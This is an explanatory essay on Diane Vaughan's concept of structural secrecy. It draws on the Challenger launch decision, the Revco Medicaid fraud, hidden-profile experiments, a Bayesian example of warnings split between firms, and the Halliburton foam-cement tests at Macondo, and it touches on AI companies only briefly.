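# Structural secrecy between contractors, operators and regulators, and whether AI repeats it

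## What structural secrecy is

Structural secrecy is a term from the sociology of organisations for the way an organisation's structure, and its relations with regulators, keep people from knowing what others are doing, even when no one is hiding it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in a 1983 study of a billing fraud in Ohio and developed it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The idea is relevant to any dangerous activity that several organisations share, from drilling an oil well to running an AI model, because each may hold evidence that another needs.

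Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), published two years after the book, defines structural secrecy as the way the structure of organisations and their regulatory relations "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". In the book's broader definition, which NHS Providers quote in a text on poor care in hospitals, patterns of information, structure, processes, transactions and regulatory relations together "systematically undermine the attempt to know and interpret situations". The word "interpret" is important because a person may have the facts and still be badly placed to see what they mean.

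### The causes

Vaughan starts from the observation that as an organisation grows, most of what happens in one part becomes invisible to the others. Division of labour, hierarchy and geography each keep people from knowing about others' tasks. Distance, which for Vaughan is social as well as physical, prevents people at the top and people doing the daily work from seeing what the other group does. Specialised knowledge makes this worse, because people doing different tasks in the same organisation may not understand each other's language. Technology also keeps changing, and anyone who wants to judge information about it has to keep up, which usually takes time from their main job.

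Two further causes of structural secrecy are attempts to remedy it. Rules that require information to be widely circulated give everyone more to read, so much of it goes unread. Executive summaries convey the main points but omit others.

Structural secrecy can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Vaughan contrasts it with individual secrecy, in which someone intentionally breaks the rules to keep information from others. NASA's managers were accused of individual secrecy after Challenger.

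### The Challenger boosters

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, where rubber-like seals called O-rings failed in the cold. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Engineers at both places had been finding damaged O-rings after flights since 1981.

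A presidential commission concluded that NASA managers had suppressed information and broken safety rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, a memoir of her research, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she believed this too at first. She changed her mind in the thirteenth month of the research, after she checked three of the most controversial alleged violations and found that the managers had followed NASA's procedures. People inside the agency knew about the O-ring damage, but its seriousness stayed hidden.

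NASA had a procedure meant to prevent this. Before each launch, the risk assessment for every component went through four levels of Flight Readiness Review. The assessment for the boosters came from a work group of NASA and Thiokol engineers and managers who dealt with them every day. At each level, people from other specialties challenged the analysis, and 150 people took part in the fourth.

The critics, however, worked from material that the work group supplied. They had too many components to read about in detail, so they relied on briefings. Arguments that took all day at the lowest level, with thick packs of charts, were reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top, by which time the contradictory data had dropped out. When a reviewer found a fault, the engineers fixed it before the next level. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, points out that each fix also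 added supporting data to the original judgement that the boosters were safe to fly. Because reviewers could challenge only what the work group presented to them, they were poorly placed to find an error in the assumptions behind it.

Vaughan's term for this is information dependency, an overseer's reliance on the people it oversees for the facts it needs to judge them. The shuttle's safety regulators had the same trouble. External panels were independent of NASA but inspected only occasionally, and Vaughan found that a problem reached them only if NASA's engineers had already classed it as serious. The internal safety offices were closer to the work, but they depended on NASA's leaders, who had cut their resources and authority. After its own investigation, a committee of the House of Representatives likewise did not expect a Flight Readiness Review to stop a flight over a design flaw that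 the project's managers had already accepted.

The problem recurred in a single telephone call on the eve of the launch. Thirty-four people at three sites, with no video link, discussed Thiokol's recommendation not to launch in the forecast cold. Partway through, the Thiokol participants left the line to confer. Four managers there reversed the recommendation without their engineers, then rejoined the call and advised NASA to launch. People in Alabama and Florida were unaware that the engineers in Utah still objected, and those engineers did not know that people at the other two sites were expecting a cancellation. Neither NASA nor Thiokol brought all the participants together afterwards to compare what they had known, and some first learned the full sequence of events from the draft of Vaughan's book.

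Vaughan's account is probably more reliable than the commission's, because she had years to study the evidence, including more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews. The commission had three months and relied on staff investigators who condensed the evidence into briefings. Of the fifteen working engineers on the call, it took public testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. Vaughan concludes that the commission itself suffered from structural secrecy, so accounts of accidents that rely mainly on an official inquiry should be read with some caution. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, criticized her reading, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." His objection has merit, because explaining why a warning failed to arrive does not settle whether somebody could have pushed it harder.

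### Structural secrecy and the culture around it

Structural secrecy is one of three factors in Vaughan's explanation, and it accounts only for why nobody outside the work group stepped in. A second factor, which she calls the production of culture, explains why the group itself thought the boosters were safe. Its members expected problems from a new and reusable design, they traced each instance of damage to a local cause and fixed it, and the next flights usually showed no damage. The third factor, the culture of production, is the pressure that came from outside the group. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself, so everyone was under pressure over cost and schedule. They were also expected to uphold an older tradition of technical rigour and follow a growing number of procedures, and following those procedures reassured them that their conclusions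 were right. Vaughan holds that none of the three factors would have been enough alone.

Together they produced the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of repeated anomalies as normal because none has yet led to disaster. An anomaly is an observation that differs from what engineers expected from the design, tests or experience. The booster engineers had predicted no O-ring damage. When some appeared in 1981, they treated it as a sign of danger, analysed it, and then declared it an acceptable risk. That decision became the precedent for accepting the next anomaly, and over the years the work group accepted more and more damage. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck it. Foam strikes had happened repeatedly, and NASA had come to treat them as a maintenance problem. Normalization takes place among the people who hold the evidence, while structural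 secrecy keeps everyone else from interrupting them.

### Origins in a billing fraud

The concept of structural secrecy began with a crime by Revco, a chain of discount drugstores. Revco supplied medicines under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, and billed the Ohio Department of Public Welfare for them. It took more than half a million dollars from the programme through a computer-generated double-billing scheme. According to *Controlling Unlawful Organizational Behavior* (Vaughan, 1983), the company believed that the money was rightfully its own.

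Vaughan's *Analogy, Cases, and Comparative Social Organization* (2014) explains how the fraud went undetected for so long. Revco submitted its claims on computer tape. The welfare department could not examine every claim, so it used a program to spot-check the tapes for irregularities, and Revco arranged the false entries so that the program missed them. The department was in the same position as the employers studied by the economist Michael Spence, whose work Vaughan drew on. Employers hiring from a large pool cannot afford to get to know every applicant well, so they rely on signals such as degrees and references. People can fake any signal that can vary, and an employer who saves money by checking less will probably not notice.

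Revco was already a case about dealings between organisations. Vaughan (1982), in *Transaction Systems and Unlawful Organizational Behavior*, argued that large organisations deal with one another through formal records, trust and rather general monitoring, so violations are unlikely to be detected. More paperwork did not solve this, because the complexity of the billing system increased the opportunities for abuse. She suggested simplifying it.

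The meaning of the term changed between the two books. In the Revco study, the division of work into specialised, separate units made it hard to see that people were breaking the law. Vaughan expected to find the same at NASA, but on her evidence, people there had followed the rules before the disaster. The later sense is stricter, and it is more useful for classifying accidents because it distinguishes a structure that blocks knowledge from a person who exploits that structure.

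### Three boundaries

Much of what went wrong with Challenger happened inside NASA. The causes on Vaughan's list also operate between separate companies, where contracts, commercial interests and legal liability are further causes. Three boundaries of this kind recur in the accidents most relevant to AI.

Structural secrecy can arise between a contractor and an operator. The operator runs an activity and answers for it, and the contractor is a separate firm it hires to do part of the work. BP was the operator of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which blew out in 2010 and destroyed the rig Deepwater Horizon. Halliburton supplied the cement, and Transocean supplied the rig and most of its crew. NASA had earlier faced a version of the problem with the shuttle. During the Apollo programme, its engineers did most of the work in house and knew the hardware at first hand. Once contracting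 out became the norm, many of them moved to supervising contractors, with a great deal of paperwork, and lost some of that direct knowledge.

Another boundary separates the maker of a machine from its users. The maker knows the design, while each user sees how the machine behaves on a given day but rarely learns how it has behaved for other users. This boundary separated the manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, from the hospitals that used it. It also separated Boeing from the airlines that flew the 737 MAX before its two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

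Information dependency is strongest between a company and its regulator. Vaughan describes their relation in terms of autonomy and interdependence. Because they are separate bodies, the regulator sees only part of what happens inside the company, often through the company's own reports. They also rely on each other, which weakens the regulator's control. The Federal Aviation Administration even let Boeing employees make some safety findings on its behalf.

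An organisation can face several of these boundaries at once. Boeing, for example, supplied aircraft to the airlines and was regulated by the FAA. Similar boundaries separate the companies that train AI models, those that build products on them and those that rent out the computers they run on. At any of these boundaries, evidence that looks weak when it is split between organisations might have been decisive if one organisation had held all of it.

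### Four ways a warning goes missing

The remedy depends on why a warning failed. Vaughan argues that the threat of punishment does little where people see their own conduct as normal. For structural secrecy, she instead favours changing how information flows, for example through detailed internal reporting, protection for whistleblowers and regulators who are often on site. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, sorted the information problems behind such failures into epistemic blind spots, risk denial and structural impediment. Those categories describe the condition of an organisation, whereas accidents are easier to compare by following a single warning in each and asking where it stopped. There are four possibilities.

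The warning may never have been produced. After the Challenger disaster, two investigators who were not engineers compared launch temperature with O-ring damage across all the flights and found a clear link with cold. The booster engineers had the data but had not made the comparison. This counts as structural secrecy only if the evidence was split between different people or groups, or if the division of labour left nobody responsible for assembling it. On the eve of the launch, mostly habit and a self-imposed deadline prevented the analysis, so its absence is better called a failure of attention.

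Someone may also hold a warning and not pass it on. This is the plainest form of structural secrecy if they had no channel or duty to pass it on, or no reason to think anyone else needed it. For example, engineers did not bring some O-ring damage to the external safety panels because they had classed it as acceptable. If there was a working channel and somebody simply forgot to use it, the cause was inattention.

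A warning can also reach someone who does not grasp it. In 1985 Boisjoly wrote a memo that warned of "catastrophe" if the booster joints went unrepaired. The commission read it as an alarm that managers had ignored. But "catastrophe" was an official NASA category for the effects of a part's failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts had the same ranking as the boosters, so on Vaughan's reading the managers saw a routine label. A warning counts as structural secrecy if it is lost in specialised language, a summary or a mass of paper, but not if a competent reader had time to read it and didn't.

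Finally, someone may deliberately withhold or falsify information that another party needs. This is concealment, not structural secrecy, even where structure made it easy, as it did for Revco. American prosecutors accused Boeing of concealment over the 737 MAX.

The hardest distinction to draw is between the last category and an unsent warning. Thiokol's four managers knew that their engineers had objected, and they did not mention it when they rejoined the call. Vaughan attributes this to the customary rules about who speaks and how launch decisions are made, though a harsher judge could call it withholding. Commercial confidentiality raises the same difficulty because firms routinely keep knowledge from competitors, as Costas and Grey observe in *Secrecy at Work*. An engineer who leaves a test result in the file because the contract requires confidentiality may not know that the client's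 safety depends on it. If she does know, she is concealing it, whatever the contract says. Vaughan's check at NASA was whether people had broken the organisation's rules. That check is weaker between companies, because a firm can write rules that keep bad news inside.

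## How warnings split among organisations fail to add up

Warnings can fail even when every organisation judges its own evidence correctly. Suppose three firms are working on the same project, and 1% of such projects have a serious defect. Each firm has made one observation that is five times as likely if the defect exists as if it doesn't. The observations are independent, meaning that if it were known whether the defect exists, one firm's observation would not help to predict another's. Everyone agrees that work should stop if the chance of a defect reaches 30%.

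Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each observation should change the firms' estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defect exists than if it does not. Here it is 5. A chance of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so one observation raises the odds to 5 to 99, which is a chance of 5 in 104, or 4.8%. Each further observation multiplies the odds by 5.

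| Observations combined | Odds of a defect | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| Two | 25 to 99 | 20.2% |
| Three | 125 to 99 | 55.8% |

A firm that knows only its own observation has good reason to carry on, because if it stopped work at a 4.8% chance of a defect, it would be wrong about 20 times for every time it was right. All three firms are in this position and none has hidden anything, yet their combined observations put the chance of a defect well above the level at which they all want to stop. Two firms that pooled their observations would still carry on. Someone has to combine all three observations, because averaging the firms' percentages would just give 4.8% again.

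### Shared origins, good news and "no concern"

The result depends on the observations being independent. If all three firms relied on the same laboratory test, they have one piece of evidence between them and the chance of a defect is still 4.8%. Observations can also be partly dependent. If, given the earlier ones, each observation after the first is only twice as likely with a defect as without one, the combined ratio is 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 and the chance is 16.8%. Whoever combines the evidence therefore needs to know the source of each piece as well as its content.

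One of the firms might instead hold reassuring evidence that is five times more likely if there is no defect than if there is one. Its ratio is one fifth, which cancels out one of the alarming observations and brings the chance of a defect back down to 4.8%. If the two firms with alarming evidence had shared it only with each other, they would have put the chance at 20.2%, so a system that collects only bad news will overstate the danger.

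The worst case is when firms share their conclusions but not their data. Suppose each firm runs a test that gives an alarming result in 50% of projects with the defect and 10% of those without it. An alarming result then has a ratio of 5, as before, and a clean result has a ratio of 50/90, or about 0.56. Neither result alone brings a firm's estimate anywhere near 30%, so each firm will report "no concern" whatever its test showed. A regulator who receives three such reports has learned nothing and should keep its estimate at 1%.

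The error is larger if the recipient takes "no concern" to mean a clean test. A firm whose own test was alarming would then lower its estimate from 4.8% to 1.5% after hearing from the other two, although all three tests were alarming and the correct figure is 55.8%. NASA's senior reviewers were in a similar position when they received two pages of conclusions about the shuttle's boosters.

### Experiments on hidden profiles

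People often fail to combine what they know even when they are in the same room. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can identify the best option only by combining facts that different members hold.

Stasser and Titus (1985) began this line of research with the experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In some groups, every member read all of this. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and those two were different for each person. Together, the members of these groups still had every fact, so they could have worked out that A was best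 by sharing what they had read.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information, although the researchers had told all the students that others might have read different things. Discussion didn't correct the bias. In the version where the facts were arranged to favour B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. The seven groups with divided information that did choose A each happened to include at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

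Stasser and Titus's explanation is partly that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person has, say, a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact known to all four group members comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

A later meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies supports the finding (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012). Groups mentioned more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts that only one person knew, by about two standard deviations, which is a very large difference. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. Discussing the unshared facts seems to matter most. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two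 professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and the quality of the decision depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Even that may not be enough, because people judge new facts in light of the preference they already hold. One set of experiments suggests that almost half of groups would still fail if they exchanged everything.

These experiments mostly used small groups working on invented problems, so their results apply only partly to firms. Pooling information was in some ways easier for the students, who shared a goal, had nothing to lose by speaking and talked face to face, whereas two contractors on a project may never meet. It was harder in other ways. Stasser and Titus collected the candidate descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to rely on memory, while firms have files, specialists and usually more time. The researchers also arranged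 the facts so that each member's share was misleading, and nobody knows how often that happens in industry. The experiments are good evidence that pooling can fail without secrecy or conflict of interest, but they don't show how often it fails between firms.

Familiarity may also help people combine what they know. *Group composition and decision making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale) describes an experiment in which groups of three tried to solve a crime. When some clues were known to only one member, groups that included people who knew each other did better than groups of strangers. Something similar may be true of companies. *Sustaining safety across organizational boundaries* (Milch and Laumann, 2018) reports interviews with 14 people from the companies working on a North Sea installation. Long-term relations between the companies seemed to make workers more willing to report errors and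 problems. The sample was small, and the interviewees were describing their own workplace.

### Turner's account of disasters

The British sociologist Barry Turner had already reached a related conclusion from real accidents in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years. He argued that disasters have an incubation period, often of years, in which events at odds with accepted beliefs about hazards build up without anyone noticing or understanding them. Then something sets off the disaster and reveals them. Bills, Costello and Cattani (2023), in *Barry Turner*, quote his view that one person can rarely cause a disaster by a single error, and that causing one usually takes time and the resources of large organisations.

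Turner found several reasons why people missed these events. Some held rigid assumptions, dismissed complaints from outsiders, or concentrated on a lesser problem that obscured a bigger one. Some did not recognise that precautions were being broken, because the rules were outdated or unclear, and others were reluctant to fear the worst. The reason closest to the Bayesian example is that information is hard to handle in complex situations. According to Choo's summary of Turner's findings, somebody often had the relevant information, but it was buried in irrelevant material, it arrived only at the moment of crisis, or the person who received it did not combine it with the rest.

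Turner called the underlying condition a "variable disjunction of information". *Codifying a crisis* (Treurniet and Wolbers, 2020) explains that each party has a slightly different set of facts, and that the parties lack the resources to combine all the information they need to understand the situation. Obtaining each fact takes resources, including time that someone could have spent obtaining another. People must therefore choose what to pass on before they know what will matter. Turner also saw that this choice depends partly on power, since powerful organisations can decide what counts as a hazard.

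Later research looked more closely at the boundaries between companies. *Interorganizational complexity and organizational accident risk* (Milch and Laumann, 2016) reviewed studies of industries where major accidents are possible and sorted the problems into economic pressures, disorganisation, diluted competence and differences between organisations. Milch and Laumann later summarised the overall pattern as a lack of shared attention, in which each company's employees were concerned mainly with their own tasks and neglected the operation as a whole.

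Milch and Laumann, in *The influence of interorganizational factors on offshore incidents*, analysed 22 investigations of incidents off Norway and found communication breakdowns between companies in 16 of them. They chose the 22 from 50 reports for showing problems between companies, so the figures do not measure how common such breakdowns are. But some of the cases resemble the example. Before a pipe ruptured and leaked gas or oil in one case, another facility had already solved a similar vibration problem. People in several of the operator's units and at the valve supplier's workshop in Bergen knew that reversing the control valves helped, but nobody told the contractor in charge of the design or the supplier's own engineering department.

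### Why firms do not pool evidence

The contractor's representatives told investigators that this was because, once the operator takes over a facility, they hear about equipment problems only if a guarantee is involved. Contracts usually specify what a firm must deliver and to whom, and a fact that affects neither payment nor warranty may have no way of reaching the people who could use it.

Liability also discourages firms from putting worries in writing, because a court may later treat the document as proof that they knew of the danger. Test results may contain trade secrets, and partners on one project often compete for the next. A supplier that reports its own faults may damage its reputation with the customers it depends on, particularly if its rivals report less. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, name blame, organisational politics and difficulties with information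 as the common barriers to learning from disasters.

These drawbacks don't have to be large to keep a firm quiet. In the example, a firm that shares an alarming result changes the decision only if both other firms have alarming results too. Given what the firm knows, the chance of that is about 2%. The firm bears all the drawbacks of sharing, but may not be the one that suffers if the defect is real. If all three firms reason like this, nobody learns that the chance of a defect is 55.8%.

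A firm may also not know that another party needs its information. The workshop in Bergen might have gladly explained the valves to anyone who asked. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European safety association, recommends learning from incidents partly because companies, subcontractors and regulators may have few other channels for discussing safety. Firms can reduce this ignorance by agreeing in advance who needs which results. Concealment on legal advice is harder to change, and changing it probably requires a legal duty to report or protection for those who do.

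### The hindsight objection

Accident investigations may make warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators know what failed, so they can pick out the few messages and test results, among thousands, that pointed to it. People at the time had to deal with all of them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted by Bills and colleagues, said that investigations examine only the systems that failed, not similar ones that didn't. Milch and Laumann acknowledge that what investigators find also depends on what they think causes accidents. Someone who looks for communication failures will probably find some.

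Among 10,000 projects like the one in the example, 100 would have the defect and 9,900 would not. With the tests described above, at least one firm would get an alarming result in about 88 of the defective projects, so an investigator who studied only the defective projects would find a missed warning in nearly nine out of ten. But at least one firm would also get an alarming result in about 2,680 of the sound projects, or roughly 30 false warnings for every real one. It would be unfair to blame a firm for failing to act on such a warning.

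The objection is much weaker against the claim that someone should have combined the evidence. All three results would be alarming in 12 or 13 of the defective projects and about 10 of the sound ones, so anyone who saw three alarming results would be right to stop. But even with pooling, about seven in eight of the defective projects would produce fewer than three alarming results, so the firms would carry on.

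Hidden-profile experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because the researchers fixed the best answer before anyone spoke. They compared groups whose members each held part of the information with groups whose members all held all of it. Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly using later knowledge. He thought it more useful to examine the procedures and habits that made their decisions seem rational, which does not require anyone to have foreseen the accident.

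The best evidence that a warning existed in a particular case is that somebody recognised the problem before the accident. Nobody needed hindsight to see that the Norwegian valves mattered, because people at another facility had already dealt with the same problem. A failed test or an earlier near miss is similar evidence if someone treated it as a problem at the time. A remark that became important only after investigators knew the cause is much weaker evidence.

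## Test results that stayed with a contractor: the Macondo cement

On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well, off the coast of Louisiana, and exploded aboard the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven men died, and at least seventeen other people were injured. The rig burned for a day and a half before it sank, and the well leaked millions of gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico over the next 87 days. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) that BP operated the well and was its main leaseholder, and that it had hired Transocean to drill the well and Halliburton to recommend, test and pump the cement.

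The cement was meant to fill the gap between the well's steel casing and the surrounding rock and keep out oil and gas, but it failed. Halliburton had tested the foam in its cement four times before the blowout, and at least three of the tests gave bad results. BP received the results of only one test before the cement job. The fullest account is the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential commission whose investigators used company emails, laboratory records and interviews.

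### What a foam stability test measures

The rock around the bottom of the well was fragile. Drilling fluid had escaped into it on 9 April, and BP's engineers feared that heavy cement would fracture it again. This strengthened the case for an earlier plan to use foamed cement, which crews make by injecting nitrogen into liquid cement. At Macondo the nitrogen was supposed to reduce the cement's density from 16.7 to 14.5 pounds per gallon.

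Foamed cement works only if the foam is stable, meaning the bubbles stay small and evenly spread until the cement sets. If they merge, the hardened cement may let oil and gas through.

Technicians test stability by whipping air into a sample in a sealed blender, aiming for the density planned for the well. They pour the foam into a cylinder, let it set and measure the density at the top and bottom. A large difference suggests that the bubbles have moved. If the densities match but are well above the target, either gas has escaped or the technicians failed to make a proper foam. Guidance from the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, sets no numerical pass mark, so someone has to judge whether a result is acceptable.

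Laboratories sometimes "condition" liquid cement by stirring it at high temperature before foaming it. Several industry experts told the commission's investigators that this makes a foam test too easy to pass, because crews at a well usually foam the cement without circulating it first. Halliburton's laboratory conditioned its samples for zero to three hours and recorded no reason for the differences.

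### Halliburton's four tests

Jesse Gagliano, the Halliburton engineer assigned to Macondo, ordered the first tests on 10 February. They used a dry cement blend left on the rig from another well. Around 13 February, a sample hardened with a density of 16.8 pounds per gallon at the top and 17.6 at the bottom. Halliburton did not send BP this result.

The laboratory tried again around 17 February, with two hours of conditioning, and got 15.9 at both ends of the sample, which was even but still far too heavy. On 8 March, Gagliano emailed BP about his plan for cementing one of the well's casings and attached a data report that included this result. He sent the same report again on 1 April, after the BP engineer Brian Morel asked for test data "well in advance".

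By the next test, around 13 April, the laboratory had water and chemicals from the rig and a recipe close to the final one. The sample set with a density of 15.7 at the top and 15.1 at the bottom. The laboratory had this result by about 15 April, five days before the blowout. On 17 April, Gagliano sent BP two laboratory reports on the cement, but neither contained the foam result, and Halliburton never sent it.

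The laboratory started its last test around 18 April and conditioned the cement for three hours, longer than before. The top and bottom of the sample both set at a density of 15.0 pounds per gallon. Halliburton regards this result as a pass. The National Commission's investigators called that arguable, because the records do not show whether the foam began at 15.0 or lost gas as it set.

It is also unclear whether anyone looked at this result in time. Halliburton's lawyers said that a computer system notified Gagliano at 4:14 pm on 19 April, more than three hours before pumping began, that all the tests were finished. They produced no evidence that he or any other Halliburton engineer had read the result before pumping began. BP received it on 26 April, six days after the blowout.

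| Approximate date | Retarder (gallons per 100 sacks) | Density at top and bottom (target 14.5) | When BP received the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 20 | 16.8 and 17.6 | Not before the job |
| 17 February | 20 | 15.9 and 15.9 | 8 March |
| 13 April | 8 | 15.7 and 15.1 | Never |
| 18 April | 8 | 15.0 and 15.0 | 26 April |

### The change of recipe

None of these tests used the recipe that went down the well. BP wanted to pump the cement slowly to protect the rock, so the cement had to stay liquid longer. On 18 April it told Halliburton to increase the retarder, a chemical that delays setting, from eight gallons per 100 sacks of cement to nine. More retarder can make foam less stable. Morel knew this, and wrote in a 17 April email that he preferred the extra pumping time "with the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen".

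Halliburton tested how quickly the nine-gallon recipe would thicken and how strong it would become, but it acknowledged in a press statement that it never tested the foam's stability (Halliburton, 2010). Samples in the February tests had taken 48 hours to set, and pumping began on the evening of 19 April, so a full test would probably have delayed the job.

Both companies had another reason to want one, because the leftover blend contained a defoamer, an additive that breaks up air bubbles. Halliburton had designed the blend for cement without foam, and its own procedures advised against foaming such a blend. In December 2009, Gagliano had told Morel and another BP engineer that leftover cement on a different rig could not be foamed for this reason. He still recommended the Deepwater Horizon's leftover blend for Macondo, with an added chemical that can counteract the defoamer. The District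 Court found that BP knew about the defoamer and probably understood the risk.

### Chevron's tests and Halliburton's reply

After the blowout, the commission asked Chevron, which had a well-regarded cement laboratory, to test the recipe. Gardner (2010), in *Cement Testing Results*, reports that Chevron ran nine foam tests and none produced a stable foam. In two, the cement settled so visibly that the staff skipped the usual stability measurements. In another, the set foam weighed 11.7 pounds per gallon at the top and 14.1 near the bottom. Conditioning the cement for three hours, as Halliburton had done, did not make the foam stable.

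Chevron had to use stock materials from Halliburton because most of the original cement had sunk with the rig, and Halliburton would not explain its test methods. But many of Chevron's other measurements, such as thickening time, were reasonably close to Halliburton's, which suggests the two laboratories were testing similar cement. The commission's investigators concluded that the foam at Macondo was very likely unstable.

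Halliburton replied on the day the commission published the results. It said the February tests were preliminary and used a different recipe and different assumptions about well conditions. It called the 13 April test irrelevant because the laboratory had used the wrong amount of cement blend, and said BP knew about the problems with that test. It said the 18 April test had shown a stable foam before BP changed the recipe. It also suggested that Chevron's results differed because Chevron had tested different materials.

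The point about February is partly fair, since those samples contained more than twice as much retarder as the final recipe. The investigators could not confirm the alleged mistake in April from the laboratory document Halliburton cited, and Halliburton refused to provide a witness to explain it. Even if the test was faulty, Halliburton had no good result on 15 April and only a few days left. The investigators thought it should have told BP immediately and started to redesign the cement. Richard Vargo, a Halliburton cementing expert, later testified that he would not choose this recipe.

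However, the unstable foam may not have caused the blowout. The District Court agreed that the cement was unstable but found that it had also gone to the wrong place. While preparing to pump it, the crew had raised the pressure in the well to clear a blockage. The court found that this broke the casing near the bottom and that most of the cement flowed out through the break. BP asked the judge to find that Halliburton's defective cement was responsible instead, and he refused in *Order As to BP's Motion to Amend the Phase One Findings* (2014).

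According to the court, a better cement recipe would not have sealed the well. The missing test results could still have mattered, because they would have given BP more reason to check the job. A team from another contractor, Schlumberger, was on the rig and ready to run a cement bond log, which uses sound to show where cement has set. BP sent the team home on the morning of 20 April. The court found that the log would have revealed the misplaced cement in time for BP to try to repair it.

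### The centralizer simulations

Halliburton had also warned BP about the position of the casing. Cement flows most easily through the widest part of the gap around a pipe. If the pipe is off-centre, the cement can leave channels of drilling mud on the narrow side, and gas may later flow through them. Centralizers hold the pipe away from the rock, and BP had six for the last section of casing.

On 15 April, Gagliano put new measurements of the well into a computer model, which predicted that six centralizers would leave channels. Further simulations showed less channelling with ten and even less with 21. He told BP's engineers that afternoon, and they had 15 more centralizers flown to the rig. When these arrived, BP found that they had separate collars. John Guide, who managed BP's well operations, worried that they would slip and jam the casing on its way down, and that fitting them would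 take ten hours, so he went back to six.

BP did not tell Gagliano clearly that it had changed its mind. He heard from a Halliburton colleague on the rig, asked BP to confirm it and got no reply. On 18 April he ran the model again, and this time the report described the potential for gas flow as "SEVERE". He emailed it to BP at 9 pm, attached to the latest instructions for the cement job. The crew had started lowering the casing into the well at 3:30 that morning.

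BP's engineers skimmed the predictions, if they read them at all. The report was highly technical and had no simple summary of the danger. One page showed the predicted channels as jagged lines on a diagram of the well, with no explanation. Gagliano did speak to Gregg Walz, a BP engineering manager, about channelling the next morning. Walz raised it with Guide, but BP went ahead with six centralizers.

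Neither company seems to have connected the prediction with a blowout. At worst, they expected to have to repair the cement, and Gagliano later said that he "did not think there would be a well control issue". The model was also inaccurate, because it included a wrong pressure figure and seven evenly spaced centralizers, whereas BP used six and placed them where it thought they would help most. The court found that using only six had not caused the cement to fail. The case is therefore weak evidence that BP ignored a correct prediction, though it is good evidence of how a warning can be taken less seriously when it passes between two companies.

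### Where the warnings stopped

Nobody produced a stability result for the nine-gallon recipe, mainly through inattention. The contract made Halliburton responsible for testing, and both it and BP knew that extra retarder increased the risk. BP could have waited for a result, but does not appear to have insisted on one.

Halliburton held the 13 February and 13 April results and did not pass them on. It could easily have done so, since Gagliano worked in BP's Houston offices, on the same floor as the Macondo team, and regularly sent the team laboratory data. The investigators accused Halliburton of reporting selectively, because on both occasions it left out an unfavourable result. The omissions could have been concealment, but inattention is the safer explanation, because the investigators found no direct evidence of intent. They thought that the people responsible for the recipe either did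 not know about the results or did not consider them serious enough.

The way the companies divided responsibility may have made the silence easier. Under the contract, BP received Halliburton's recommendations "as opinions only". Under BP's own guidance, it was "unacceptable" for its engineers to rely on a service company's expertise. After the blowout, though, BP said it had relied on Halliburton to point out problems with the cement, while Halliburton said evaluating the risks was BP's job. Gagliano testified that, with so few centralizers, he would have recommended a cement bond log, but that he "was never asked". Guide had asked at the meeting on the morning of 20 April whether to run one, and nobody there, including the Halliburton employees, said yes.

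Halliburton had a similar gap internally. The investigators found no evidence that a supervisor or senior expert had reviewed the final recipe. A consultant who examined Halliburton's work for BP in 2007 had praised its laboratory staff for their testing but noted that they had little experience evaluating the data. If Gagliano did not read the 18 April result, it probably stayed with people whose job was to run the test. This is closer to structural secrecy, although a notice in his inbox should have prompted him to look.

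The 17 February result reached BP six weeks before the blowout, and BP did not act on it. Halliburton's report was hard to use because it gave density as specific gravity (about 1.9 instead of 15.9 pounds per gallon) and gave no standard for a good result. A BP representative later said, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests."

This explanation is only partly convincing. The court found that BP understood the importance of the tests and had specifically asked for the results. BP also employed a cementing expert, Erick Cunningham, who could have interpreted them. On 8 March, the day Gagliano first sent the report, Cunningham warned Morel that the oil-based drilling fluid at Macondo could destabilise foam. The court found that Cunningham reviewed Halliburton's recommendation, but the National Commission's investigators found no sign that anyone had shown him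 the foam recipe or the test data. When he read the recipe after the blowout, he immediately raised several concerns, including one about the defoamer.

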